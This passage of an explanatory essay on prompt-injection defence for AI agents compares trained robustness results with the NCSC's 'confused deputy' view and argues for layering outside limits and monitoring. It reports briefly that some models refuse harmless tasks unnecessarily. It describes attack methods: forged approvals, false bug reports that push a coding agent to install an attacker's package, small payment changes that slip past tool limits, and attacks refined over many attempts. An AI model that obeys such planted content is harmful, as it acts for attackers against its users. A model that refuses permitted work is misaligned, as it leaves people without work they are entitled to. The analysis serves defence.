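The main evidence against pessimism is that some trained models now resist determined attackers most of the time. SecPO failed on seven of 80 AgentDojo task pairs, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 4% and 17%. Chen and colleagues also list an adaptive attack success rate of 86% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for the later GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 had the advantage of reasoning before it acted. They conclude that a model alone can be very robust, which weakens the common claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure.

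These results don't contradict the impossibility argument, because they concern a different problem. SecPO's developers assume correct trust labels and a strict rule that untrusted text has no authority. An agent following this rule gives no weight to an emailed claim of approval even when it is true, so an attacker gains nothing by imitating a genuine one. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the agent must infer the label from context, and cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper as an example.

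Reliable labels therefore make the problem much easier, if the job allows such a strict rule. The inbox assistant can summarise an email without giving its sender any authority. The refund agent must act on approvals, so its designers would have to move them into a channel with a trusted label, such as the company's accounting system.

The agent also can't tell from a label whether the data is true. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to move from commands to misleading information. For example, a coding agent might conclude from a false bug report that it should install a certain package, which the attacker controls. The report contains no instruction for the agent to ignore. Near-target attacks on question answering may work in a similar way.

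Chen and colleagues do not think prompt injection is solved either. They point out that some models appear secure partly because they refuse too much. Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of AgentDyn's 60 harmless tasks, compared with 43 for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B and 50 for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to unnecessary refusals.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's view

In December 2025, before most of these results, David C warned that prompt injection may never be fully curable. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody can fix them in the same way. He therefore advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to be wary of any product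 that claims to stop them.

The newer results don't refute this. A model that fails on seven of 80 tasks falls well short of the complete protection that parameterised queries give against SQL injection. But his argument is about whether anyone can eliminate the flaw, and he doesn't estimate how rare successful attacks could become. SecPO suggests that training can reduce them a good deal further than was evident in 2025. In July 2026, Help Net Security wrote that the prevailing view among security researchers was still that prompt injection can't be prevented.

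His comparison with SQL injection is a good reason not to wait for better models. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few sites were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before planning for prompt injection.

### Combining training with outside limits

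David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Trained judgement and restrictions of this kind fail in different places:

| Failure | Trained judgement | Outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction to send a file to a stranger | Usually ignores it | A list of approved recipients blocks it |
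| An unnecessary script presented as part of a repair | Sometimes runs it | A sandbox can contain the damage |
| A forged approval for a refund | May not be able to tell it from a real one | A lookup in the company's records can settle it |
| A wrong time or figure in a summary | May notice it | Have nothing to block, because writing a summary is allowed |
| A break-in through a flaw in the surrounding software | Plays no part | Updates and access controls can prevent it |

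The combined protection depends on how far the failures overlap:

P(harm) = P(model obeys) × P(limits allow the action, given that the model obeys)

If the model obeys 8.8% of attacks and the limits allow one in ten of the resulting actions, about 0.9% of attacks succeed. But an attacker who knows the limits will choose an action they allow, and the limits then stop none of the attacks that the model obeys. For example, an attacker might change a payment from 50 to 51. Limits on the agent's tools would not catch this, because the agent has permission to make payments, the recipient is correct, and the amount is ordinary. The remaining protection is the model's judgement or a user who compares the payment with earlier ones.

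Training is also useful when limits such as sandboxes fail, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction doesn't need a sandbox to contain it. Chen and colleagues argue for several layers of defence partly because sandboxes have failed too, and cite recent escapes, including two from the sandbox around OpenAI's coding agent.

Monitoring can make the two layers stronger together. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Training forces them to refine it for longer. Successful AgentDojo attacks on SecPO needed a median of 96 attempts, which gives an operator many chances to notice. This helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download SecPO's weights and practise on them in private, and the emails written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked on other companies' models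 at the first attempt.
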